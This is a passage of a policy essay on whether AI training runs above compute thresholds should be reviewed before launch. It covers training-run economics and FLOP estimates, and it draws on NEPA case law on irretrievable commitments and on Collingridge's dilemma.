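# Reviewing large AI training runs before they begin

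## Large training runs and the points at which they can be reviewed

AI developers make their most capable models in training runs, in which thousands of linked chips process a body of data and adjust the model's weights. For the largest models, this computation runs continuously for weeks or months. The weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Since 2023 governments have considered rules that apply to the training run as well as to the resulting product, and have adopted a few. The mildest require a developer to tell an authority that it plans a very large run. Stricter proposals would require an outside body to assess or approve the plan before the run starts.

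Before a training run begins, the developer can still change the data, the size of the model or the safeguards, or cancel the project, but there is no model to test, so any claim about its abilities is a forecast. After the run, testers can examine the model itself, but by then the developer has spent the money, holds the weights and has strong commercial reasons to use them. This trade-off affects whether a government or independent body should be told about, assess or approve a very large run before the developer uses the computing power. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) resolved a similar trade-off for public projects by requiring review before any irretrievable commitment of resources.

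### From chip orders to release

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into design, training, enhancement and deployment, and treats each stage as a possible point of intervention. These stages begin rather late for early review, because developers commit very large sums before anyone has designed the model.

Before a large training run can begin, the developer needs chips and electric power. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front cost at $38 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains, so their early commitment takes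 the form of a contract. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed about $895.4 billion in committed spending, most of it for computing power and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. According to the same filing, computing power bought at short notice cost Anthropic significantly more than computing power under its multi-year deals and helped push the company into an operating loss, which gives developers a reason to sign early and for long periods.

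The linked chips, together with their power and cooling, form a cluster. Before giving a large part of a cluster to a single run, a developer makes many smaller runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists the work done at this stage, which includes experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing which ideas work, and training models that are never released to customers. Some of the experiments are rehearsals for the final run, and Epoch AI notes that people in the field often call them "derisking runs". According to Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers do them to be sure they have the algorithm right before committing to a long and costly run.

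The decision to launch comes next and fixes the model's design, the data and the number of chips. This is the last chance to review the run before training begins, and keeping a cluster waiting during the review costs money every day.

The first phase of the run, and usually the largest, is pretraining on broad data. Pretraining is part of training, though its name can suggest a stage before it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, uses the word in both senses, referring to the "pre-training dataset" used in this phase and to a "pre-training 'heads-up'" that governments would receive before the run. It is safer to use "pretraining" only for the phase and "before training" for anything earlier.

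During pretraining, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and can test them, so someone could review the model partway through the run as well as at its start and end. Post-training follows. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A developer can repeat post-training on the same expensive pretrained model to make several products. The company's own staff also use the model internally, sometimes before training is finished. Release to outside users is the last step, and the only one that the public reliably sees.

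### Counting the compute

Laws that single out large runs mostly do so by the amount of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with decimals, and the count is the total over the whole run. For language models Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or piece of a word. If training repeats the same data, its tokens count again on each pass. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the weight afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, and the rule counts only those weights.

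By this rule, an invented model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI uses as its yardstick, can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real runs fall well short of that maximum because chips wait for memory and for each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. At 40%, a single chip would need about 3.5 million days and a cluster of 50,000 would need 70. Across the full range of utilisation, the cluster would need 56 to 94 days. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the 70-day run would cost between $126 million and $253 million.

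The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and several US measures use 10^26. The invented run passes the lower threshold on its sixth day and the higher one on its fifty-ninth. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate. If one run could use all of it at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two days. An authority that first heard of such a run when it crossed that threshold would have almost no time to respond.

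The developer, however, knows the inputs to this calculation before launch, so it can say in advance whether a run will cross a given threshold. Outsiders have much less information. When a company publishes too little for a direct count, Epoch AI infers the compute from how well the model performs. It labels its weakest estimates, including the one for GPT-4, as ones that could be too high or too low by a factor of about 31. A statute also has to specify how to count operations, including whether to adjust for numerical precision and whether to include fine-tuning. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision, so it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. It records fine-tuning separately from the main total.

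### The largest runs in 2026

The largest training run in Epoch AI's undated summary of its findings produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take close to five months on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and renting the chips would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Larger runs have probably taken place since. Training compute for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the biggest runs would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its trend implies around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

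Run length has grown more slowly. Epoch AI found that training time rose about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released after 2020. It also calculated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that started later with better chips and algorithms could overtake them. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies that a frontier run at the end of 2026 would last roughly seven and a half months, but this is an extrapolation.

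Cost figures are less certain. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which would multiply them by about sixty over the same period. The most likely explanation is that the chart covers only models with a published cost estimate, and the most expensive recent models have none. These figures include only energy and a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its working life the run uses, so they are far below the price of the data centre.

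Final training runs are a small part of what a developer spends on compute. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final runs behind released models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed enough in their listing documents for the same calculation, which gave 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough guess about one model family, Hailuo, and drops to about 12% without it. The sample is only three companies, and the percentages are shares of spending, not of computation performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation.

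Serving users takes much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after R&D took the larger share in 2024. Anthropic devoted a larger share to R&D than OpenAI did in 2025, spending $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total cloud spending in 2024 at $6.8 billion, so final runs took about 7% of its compute spending that year.

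A rule that applies only to the final training run misses most of the work leading up to it, and the final run can shrink even as the total compute used for development grows. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the total, including experiments, probably still rose, because the company's projected spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in a year.

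### Four kinds of duty

Public debate often conflates duties that have little in common. They differ in when they apply and whether they can stop a training run.

| Duty | When it applies | Can it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before the run, sometimes with updates during it | No. The authority learns of the plan but cannot refuse it |
| Required self-assessment | Before the run, during it, or both | Only if the developer acts on its own findings |
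| Approval | Before the run | Yes. Without a licence, permit or charter the run may not start |
| Pre-release review | After training, before outside users get the model | No. At most it delays or prevents release |

The possible contents of a notification are fairly settled. Belfield proposes that developers share the expected start and end dates, the expected FLOP, a description of the data, the expected capability level, the cluster's location, the security measures, and the names of the testers and how many weeks they will have. Officials can check several of these items against one another. For example, they can use the duration, compute and dataset size to judge whether the developer's capability forecast is plausible, though how well anyone can make such forecasts before training is itself a large question. Belfield concedes that rivals could learn about release dates and costs from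 a public notice, and proposes sending the sensitive details only to governments. The paper also argues that companies already have all of this information, so writing it down would cost little compared with the run. That seems right for notification, but the argument does not apply to approval, where the main burden is the delay.

Self-assessment has a voluntary precedent. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training", where appropriate. A legal version would make these assessments compulsory and might let a regulator inspect the results, but the developer would still decide whether to go ahead.

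Proposals to require approval vary widely in how many runs they would cover. The most far-reaching is a draft international agreement from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it can proceed safely. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), the agreement would require developers to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and get approval for them, and would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times larger than the largest run the agreement would allow. A permit system with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would impose the same kind of legal duty but would cover only a few dozen models.

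Reviewers have the best evidence in a pre-release review, because the model already exists. But a review at that point is too late to affect how the developer trained the model, and unless the rules also cover internal use, the company's staff may already have been using the model for some time.

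## NEPA's rule that review come before an irretrievable commitment

NEPA took effect on 1 January 1970. When a federal agency proposes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of the consequences. If the agency does not expect significant effects, or cannot tell, it writes a shorter environmental assessment, then either issues a finding of no significant impact or prepares the full statement. Courts and regulators created the rule that this work must come before any irretrievable commitment of resources, basing it on a phrase in the Act that Congress had used for another purpose.

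### How a disclosure became a deadline

The phrase "irretrievable commitment" comes from section 102(2)(C), which lists what an impact statement must contain. The agency must describe the action's foreseeable environmental effects, its unavoidable harms, a reasonable range of alternatives, and the relation between short-term uses and long-term productivity. In the current wording of U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), clause (v) adds "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve. Congress inserted the word "Federal" in 2023, as Spies notes in a legal commentary on that year's amendments. Until then, the clause covered commitments of any resources.

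Clause (v) requires disclosure but sets no date for it. An agency could comply by listing every acre and dollar it was about to lose for good. The Act addresses timing elsewhere, but loosely. The impact statement must be part of "every recommendation or report on proposals" for major actions, and it must accompany the proposal through the agency's own review. In Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), the Supreme Court held that the statement is due when an agency makes such a proposal.

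In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that advises the President, issued detailed rules that bound every agency. Agencies had to begin the review "at the earliest possible time" and finish it early enough to inform the decision, so that officials could not use it to justify a choice they had already made. For projects that agencies carried out themselves, the deadline was the "go/no-go" stage. While a review was pending, neither agencies nor applicants could take steps that would harm the environment or narrow the choice of alternatives.

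The appeals courts made the rule more precise. By 1979 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required the impact statement before any irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources. NEPA itself had listed such commitments only as a topic the statement must cover.

### Calvert Cliffs and the half-built reactor

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit argued for such a deadline before the regulations existed, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), its first decision interpreting NEPA.

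The Atomic Energy Commission licensed nuclear plants in two steps, a permit to build and then a licence to operate. Some plants, including Calvert Cliffs on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, had received construction permits before the Commission had to comply with NEPA and were still being built. For these plants the Commission collected environmental reports from the permit holders and had its staff draft impact statements, but it refused to act on them until the plant was finished and its owner applied for an operating licence. Before then it would not consider changing the design, temporarily halting construction, or adding new equipment to the parts already built. It defended the policy by saying that a "national power crisis" made delay unacceptable.

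The D.C. Circuit rejected this, mostly because of the cost of late changes. Nobody had weighed environmental harm before construction began, so the design probably included features that a proper review would have ruled out, and altering a finished plant could be extremely expensive. At the licence hearing the Commission would have to impose that expense on the owner or tolerate the damage. The judges thought it "all too probable" that it would tolerate the damage, and the hearing might then become "a hollow exercise". So the review had to take place while changes were still affordable, and the court told the Commission to consider a temporary halt to construction very seriously. The judges accepted that this could delay the plants, but said that any NEPA review causes some delay and that the delay should come when it can still do some good. They also saw no need to repeat the whole study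 at the licence stage unless new information turned up.

The Commission kept its legal power over these plants, because it could still have refused a licence to a finished one. The court was troubled by the economic commitment, which was made with the utility's money, not the government's. Two years later, in Scientists' Institute v. AEC, the same court applied NEPA to an entire research programme for a new type of reactor.

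### Oil leases and the power to refuse

In the 1980s, appeals courts hearing cases about oil and gas leases on federal land used a different test. They asked whether the government could still forbid the harmful activity after signing the lease.

In 1983 the D.C. Circuit ruled against land agencies over oil leases in the Palisades, a roadless area that the government was still considering for wilderness protection. The agencies had argued that a lease by itself disturbs nothing, and that they could study each drilling plan when it arrived because a company needs further approvals before it drills. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983), the Forest Service broke the law by issuing leases without either an impact statement or conditions that ruled out surface disturbance.

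The court based its decision on those conditions. Some leases contained a "no surface occupancy" clause, which barred the company from building or drilling on the land without specific further approval. Under the other leases, the government could attach reasonable conditions to a drilling permit but could not refuse it. The court allowed the agency either to keep the power to forbid all building and drilling and postpone the study until a company submitted a concrete plan, or to give up that power and complete the full study before issuing the lease.

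In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit applied the same test to a much larger sale. The government had sold about 709 leases on 1.3 million acres of the Flathead and Gallatin national forests in Montana, after short assessments that found no significant impact. A no-surface-occupancy clause covered all the land in 57 leases and part of the land in about 500 more. The court held that a company with a fully restricted lease had acquired little more than a right of first refusal, so the government had not yet committed the land. It compared such a lease to a preliminary permit for a hydroelectric project, which only gives the applicant priority over later applicants. Waiving the clause later would itself be a commitment and would need an impact statement first.

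Leases without the clause were already commitments. The government could regulate the roads, wells and pipelines, but it could not ban them all, because that would have defeated the purpose of the lease. The court's main reason was that an impact statement has to consider the option of doing nothing, and that analysis is useless if the government has already sold the right to proceed.

The government also objected that nobody knew whether or where companies would find oil, so a statement at the leasing stage would be largely guesswork. The Ninth Circuit replied that uncertainty does not excuse an agency from estimating the effects before it gives up the power to prevent them. If the agency thought it knew too little, it could sell only restricted leases and wait. On this view, an agency with poor forecasts has a reason to keep its veto. An authority reviewing a planned training run would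 also have only forecasts.

The same panel, by two votes to one, rejected this solution under the Endangered Species Act. Every lease in the two forests let the government forbid activity that would endanger a protected species, and wildlife officials planned a new consultation at each stage of development. The court held that the Act still required one opinion at the outset, using the best data available and covering the whole project from leasing to abandonment. Unlike NEPA, the Act also has an outright ban, during a consultation, on irreversible or irretrievable commitments that would close off less harmful alternatives. A legislature that wants early review therefore has at least two models. It can let officials defer the study for as long as they keep a veto, or require a full forecast at the outset even when they have a veto.

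### Park County and the case for waiting

The Tenth Circuit, which covers several Rocky Mountain states, had taken a more relaxed view of leasing in *Park County Resource Council, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1987). The challengers attacked both an oil and gas lease and the government's later approval of Marathon Oil's application to drill. The court rejected their argument that issuing a lease on national forest land always requires an impact statement, and held that in this case the plans for development "were not concrete enough at the leasing stage" to justify one. Unlike the courts in *Conner* and *Peterson*, which asked what the agency could still refuse, it asked how much the agency could know about development when it issued the lease.

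After Conner, oil companies asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. In its *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, the U.S. Department of Justice agreed with the companies that Conner was wrong but urged the Court not to take the case. It argued that Conner, Peterson and Park County differed on their facts and did not clearly conflict on the law. Conner involved more than 700 leases on largely pristine land. Peterson involved only 28,000 acres without the protective clause, but they lay inside a 247,000-acre area under study as possible wilderness. None of the land in Park County had that status.

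The facts did differ, but this explanation understates the courts' disagreement. The Conner judges said that missing details could not excuse the absence of a study, while the Tenth Circuit accepted them as a good enough reason. The U.S. Department of Justice made a stronger point when it warned that the Conner rule could prove unmanageable if judges went on to demand information about future drilling that nobody can have when a lease is sold. An early study is of little use if most of it is speculation. Even so, the government was already preparing an impact statement for the roadless land, roughly half the leased area, so it evidently thought a useful study was possible there.

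### A promise to support a whale hunt

Most of these disputes involved a permit or a lease, but in the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) the alleged commitment was a promise of diplomatic support.

The Makah, a tribe on the coast of Washington State, had hunted gray whales for about 1,500 years and kept the right to do so in an 1855 treaty. They stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the species. When the government took these whales off the endangered list in 1994, the tribe asked it for help getting a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose the quota and help manage the hunt, without having done an environmental assessment.

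NOAA promised an environmental assessment only in July 1997, after a lawyer for two campaign groups complained, and circulated a draft 28 days later. On 13 October it signed a second, very similar agreement with the Makah tribe. It published the final assessment on 17 October, with a finding of no significant impact, and the whaling commission's annual meeting opened the next day. The commission approved a joint Russian and American quota, based on an average of four whales a year for the Makah.

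Two of the three judges held that NOAA had committed itself when it signed the contract in March 1996. Because the agency had not made its promise conditional on the assessment's result, an unfavourable result might have forced it to break the contract. The judges also thought it "highly likely" that the promise had slanted the assessment in favour of the hunt. Under their ruling, an agency may still explore a proposal, and even name a preferred option, before it finishes the study, as long as it does not bind itself.

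Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting, accepted that study must come before an irretrievable commitment but did not think NOAA had made one, though he called the question close. The agency still had to issue regulations before whaling could begin. The 1997 agreement did not oblige it to do so, and no court would have ordered it to keep its promise. He also thought it wasteful to require the study so early, and compared this to booking the hall and paying the band before the couple is engaged. The assessment ran to 200 single-spaced pages with expensive expert work, and in 1996 the whaling commission seemed unlikely to approve any hunt.

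If the Conner test applies, Kleinfeld seems to have the stronger argument, because the government still had a further decision to make. The majority's position is easier to defend on practical grounds, because an agency that had signed two agreements and lobbied other countries for the hunt was unlikely to refuse it at the last step. Calvert Cliffs raised a similar concern about a regulator that also kept the legal power to refuse.

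The decisions, including several that the judges in Conner and Metcalf relied on, come out as follows.

| Step the agency took | What it could still do | Irretrievable commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to build a reactor | Refuse the operating licence, after the owner had paid for the plant | Likely, once the plant is complete |
| Option contract for water | Nothing on its own authority | Yes |
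| Oil lease without a no-surface-occupancy clause | Regulate drilling but not ban it | Yes |
| Oil lease with that clause | Forbid all use of the surface | No |
| Preliminary hydroelectric permit | Refuse the licence | No |
| Water contract conditional on a later study and approval | Refuse approval | No |
| Tentative logging schedule | Change the schedule | No |
| Agreement to seek a whaling quota | Withhold regulations, at the price of a broken promise | Yes, by two votes to one |

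### When the review came too late

Judges have responded to late reviews in several ways. In Calvert Cliffs, the D.C. Circuit sent the rules back to the Commission and left it to decide whether to halt construction. The trial court in Conner was stricter, setting aside the decisions to issue the leases and barring new ones until the government complied. The Ninth Circuit upheld the trial court's NEPA ruling for leases without the protective clause. In Realty Income Trust v. Eckerd (1977), the D.C. Circuit let a building project go ahead although the impact statement had reached Congress late. Nobody was disputing the statement's contents by the time of the appeal, and the judges saw no point in ordering "a vain or useless thing".

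The Metcalf majority ordered NOAA to set aside its finding, suspend the agreement with the tribe and start the review again. The judges questioned whether officials who had already promised their support could now be trusted to examine the hunt fairly. They considered requiring a full impact statement instead of another short assessment, but asked only for a new assessment "free of the previous taint" and left the agencies to work out how to achieve that. If the case came back, the agencies would have to prove that they had been objective. The Ninth Circuit thought a modest further delay would do no harm, since the tribe had gone seventy years without hunting.

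Kleinfeld thought the exercise pointless because nobody had found an error in the original assessment. He argued that agencies study the projects they already want, and that policy choices are among the hardest things in government to change. If judges treat signs of preference as proof of bias, officials will keep their preferences out of the files and pick report writers who share them. He would have judged the document by whether it stated the facts without distortion. In his view, such studies are useful mostly after the agency has decided. A published study gives Congress and the project's opponents information that only the agency would otherwise have, and the public can later check the agency's actions against it.

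Later events suggest that he was right to doubt a repeat assessment by the same officials. Told to try again without bias, they again found no significant impact in 2001. In Anderson v. Evans, the Ninth Circuit then required the full impact statement that it had not ordered in Metcalf. This is only one case, and the second finding could have been sincere.

### The rule since 2025

The government-wide regulations no longer exist. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized on 8 January 2026 a repeal that the Council had announced in February 2025. The Council repealed the rules because it concluded that it no longer had the authority to bind other agencies, only to advise them. It had issued the binding rules in 1978 on President Carter's order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The repeal removed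 the requirement to start the review early, the go/no-go deadline and the limits on action during a review. Agencies now follow their own procedures. Many, including the departments of Defense, Energy, the Interior and Transportation, issued new ones around the end of June 2025.

The Supreme Court weakened judicial enforcement of NEPA in the same period. On 29 May 2025, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a case about a proposed railway in Utah, it told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" in NEPA cases. The Council on Environmental Quality quotes the Court's complaint that a modest procedural requirement had become a roadblock. The Court added that a project does not necessarily lose its approval because its impact statement was flawed, at least where there is no reason to think a better one would have changed the agency's decision.

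The timing rule still has a basis in the Act. The impact statement must accompany the proposal and analyse the alternatives, including not acting. Under a definition Congress added in 2023, a "proposal" exists when an agency has a goal, is actively preparing to decide how to reach it, and "can meaningfully evaluate its effects". This definition supports the timing rule by placing the study before the decision. But it also lets a reluctant agency make the argument that succeeded in Park County, that it does not yet know enough to evaluate the effects.

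The precedents also stand, but some have lost part of their legal basis. The Metcalf court described the timing rule as its reading of regulations that no longer exist. Calvert Cliffs is less affected, because there were no binding regulations in 1971 and the court relied on the statute alone, especially the command to comply "to the fullest extent possible", which is still in section 102.

An agency could also now argue that only commitments of federal resources trigger the deadline, because Congress added "Federal" to the disclosure clause in 2023. The amendment changed only that clause, but the courts took the wording of their deadline from it. The argument would be easy to reject on the facts of Conner, where the resource was national forest, but harder in Calvert Cliffs, where the half-built reactor belonged to a private utility.

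The most secure part of the doctrine is therefore the rule from the lease cases that an agency must do the study before signing away its power to refuse. The remedy in Metcalf looks the weakest, because the court threw out an assessment without identifying a mistake in it.

### Who the rule binds, and to what

NEPA binds federal agencies, not private developers. It affected the owner of Calvert Cliffs only because a nuclear plant needs a federal licence, and the oil companies in Montana only because they wanted federal land. Training an AI model requires no general federal licence, so when a company starts a run on its own or rented chips, no agency has a decision to review. The definition of "major Federal action" that Congress added in 2023 also excludes private projects with little or no federal funding, and those with little federal involvement whose outcome an agency cannot control.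 Part of a data centre's construction might still need a federal permit, which could trigger a NEPA review. But that review would cover environmental effects, such as air pollution or water use, and not the model's capabilities.

The Act also requires only that an agency study the damage honestly, after which it may decide to go ahead anyway. Judges can set aside a decision because officials skipped the procedure or followed it in the wrong order, but the D.C. Circuit said in 1971 that courts probably cannot overturn the choice itself unless it is arbitrary or clearly gives too little weight to the environment. In Conner, the power to forbid drilling came from the government's control of the land and the terms of the leases. NEPA only prevented officials from giving that power away before they had studied the consequences.

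Under NEPA, the agency writes its own study or supervises a draft by the project's sponsor. The nearest equivalent for AI is a required self-assessment, but under NEPA outsiders can sue, and a court can undo a decision made too early. A law that applied the timing rule to private training runs would have to put a public body in charge of some decision about the run. It would also have to give that body the power to refuse a run if the body were meant to do more than study it.

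## Which step in AI development is the irretrievable commitment

NEPA requires review before an irretrievable commitment. A legislature that borrowed this rule for AI would have to decide which step in development counts as that commitment. The candidates range from signing a contract for chips to publishing the finished weights, and years can separate them. Most NEPA cases offer limited help because they concern familiar things such as leases and roads. The closest precedent is the D.C. Circuit's *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), where the court had to decide when review was due for a technology not yet on the market.

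### The breeder reactor and the crystal ball

A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, by turning common uranium into plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission built experimental breeders in the 1950s, and in 1968 it issued a ten-volume plan for a competitive breeder industry. In June 1971 President Nixon committed the country to completing a demonstration plant by 1980. Federal funding rose from $90.3 million in the 1971 fiscal year to $130 million in the next, and the Commission expected the total to exceed $2 billion. It forecast that 49 commercial breeders would follow in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the 2000s (Golub 1974, *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs*).

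The Commission accepted that it had to write an impact statement for each test facility and demonstration plant, but it resisted writing one for the whole programme. It argued mainly that NEPA covered only particular facilities, but also that the programme was still so remote and unsettled that a statement would require it "to look into the crystal ball". The trial court agreed that no statement was due yet, because the work was still at the research stage.

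The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling. It compared developing a technology to granting a licence, since both allow other people to build things that affect the environment. It also thought a review would come too late if the Commission waited until breeders were commercially ready, because by then the investment in them "acts to compel their application". One explanation is that before development starts, the whole cost of inventing the breeder counts against it. Afterwards that money can't be recovered, so the breeder looks cheap beside alternatives that still need years of research. The judges added that the country's choices about research money would largely determine which energy technologies it had 10, 20 or 30 years later.

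The judges answered the crystal-ball objection by saying that an impact statement is supposed to contain forecasts and can also admit which effects are unknown. "NEPA requires predictions, but not prophecy," they wrote. When the Commission wanted money, it had shown Congress a cost-benefit analysis with projections beyond the year 2000, which didn't try to quantify the environmental costs. The judges thought that if such forecasts were good enough to win funding, similar ones would be good enough for planning how to limit the damage.

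The court still had to decide when the review was due. The trial judge had said that nobody needs an impact statement at the stage of E = mc², but that one must exist long before a thousand breeder reactors are running. The D.C. Circuit agreed that a very early statement would be guesswork and a very late one would be accurate but of little use. It proposed four questions for deciding when to write one. The table gives the court's answers for the breeder reactor beside the likely answers for a very large training run that a developer is about to start.

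| Question | Breeder programme in 1973 | Large training run about to start |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the technology to become viable, and how soon? | Very likely, within about ten years | Likely, within months, though some runs fail or lead to no product |
| How much do people already know about its effects and the alternatives? | A good deal. The Commission had estimates of the waste from one plant and of the number of plants | The compute, data and model size, but only forecasts of what the model will be able to do |
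| How far are commitments growing and options closing? | The government was spending over $100 million a year, which slowed work on rival designs | It depends on which step counts as the commitment |
| How severe could the effects be? | 600,000 cubic feet of high-level waste by 2000, dangerous for hundreds of years | Experts disagree, and some expect catastrophe |

The court left the first judgement to the agency, but it wanted agencies with long research programmes to reconsider the question regularly, perhaps every year, and to give reasons whenever they decided to wait. The court found that the Commission had no rational basis for waiting longer. The plaintiffs had not asked for a halt, so the court did not consider one. The Commission's eventual statement on the programme ran to 4,300 pages, according to *Appropriate Scope of an Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), a law review note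 on how agencies divide up their projects.

The judges were too confident about the breeder's prospects. The same note records that by March 1975 the expected date for a competitive reactor had slipped to 2010. In 1983 Congress stopped funding the demonstration plant. This doesn't make the early study a mistake, but it suggests that a government can still resist the pressure to use a technology that comes from having spent heavily on it.

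### Kleppe and the need for a proposal

The four questions did not last long as a general test. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1975), environmental groups wanted one impact statement for coal mining across the Northern Great Plains, a region covering parts of four states. The Interior Department had commissioned studies of the whole region but denied having a regional plan. The court said that officials could "dream out loud" without a statement, but needed one once a plan took tangible form. It thought the evidence showed that the department was preparing such a plan. Of the four questions, it could answer those about available information and severity, but not those about likelihood and closing options. It sent the case back for the department to decide whether a statement was due, and kept in force an order against four mining plans.

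The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). The majority held that judges had no authority to weigh factors of their own and demand a statement before the agency had made a proposal. It added a practical reason, which was that without a regional plan nobody could predict how much mining would take place, so a regional statement would have had nothing definite to analyse.

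Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, accepted most of the ruling but defended the four-question test. According to Harrell's summary in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club, 427 U.S. 390 (1976)* (1977), Marshall thought that a court that can step in only after a proposal appears cannot ensure that officials consider the environment early enough. He also thought the test was narrow enough to protect agencies from undue interference.

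Kleppe may have left the breeder decision intact. The Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) noted that the Atomic Energy Commission admitted to having a programme, while the Interior Department denied having one, and doubted that the justices would have rejected the four questions in the breeder case. It also warned that agencies could now structure their activities to limit their NEPA duties, especially when they only approved private projects.

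An AI law would face the same problem with companies. If review were required only once a developer had a proposal, the developer could call its plans exploratory until the day it started the run. The law would have to specify what the developer must file and when. A compute threshold works fairly well as a trigger because it does not depend on how the developer describes its plans. The breeder questions are too open-ended to serve as a legal trigger, but they could help a legislature choose where to set one.

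### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the same conflict in more general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol.

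*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and fix it before it does much damage. On this view, whether anyone can still reverse the step that produced a model matters more than whether a regulator can predict what the model will do.

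Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some forecast of the mistakes it would correct. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, either. He also thinks most technologies fall between the two extremes, so people can make reliable predictions to some degree. This seems right, and it applies to training runs too. Delaying a run to keep it easy to cancel makes sense only if there is some reason to think cancelling might be necessary.

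*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law review article, compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds it real but not absolute. Governments have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where the effects of a failure are hard to calculate but a limited number of competent organisations can build in several layers of protection. Technologies with broad and poorly defined capabilities have been among the hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI models seem to belong to this group. But the largest training runs take place in a few clusters controlled by technically capable companies, so governments may find it easier to control the runs than to understand them.

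Regulation often lags behind a technology and then catches up. According to the article, this counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### Three meanings of "irretrievable"

Judges have used the phrase "irretrievable commitment" for several kinds of loss, which usually occurred together in the NEPA cases but often occur separately in AI development.

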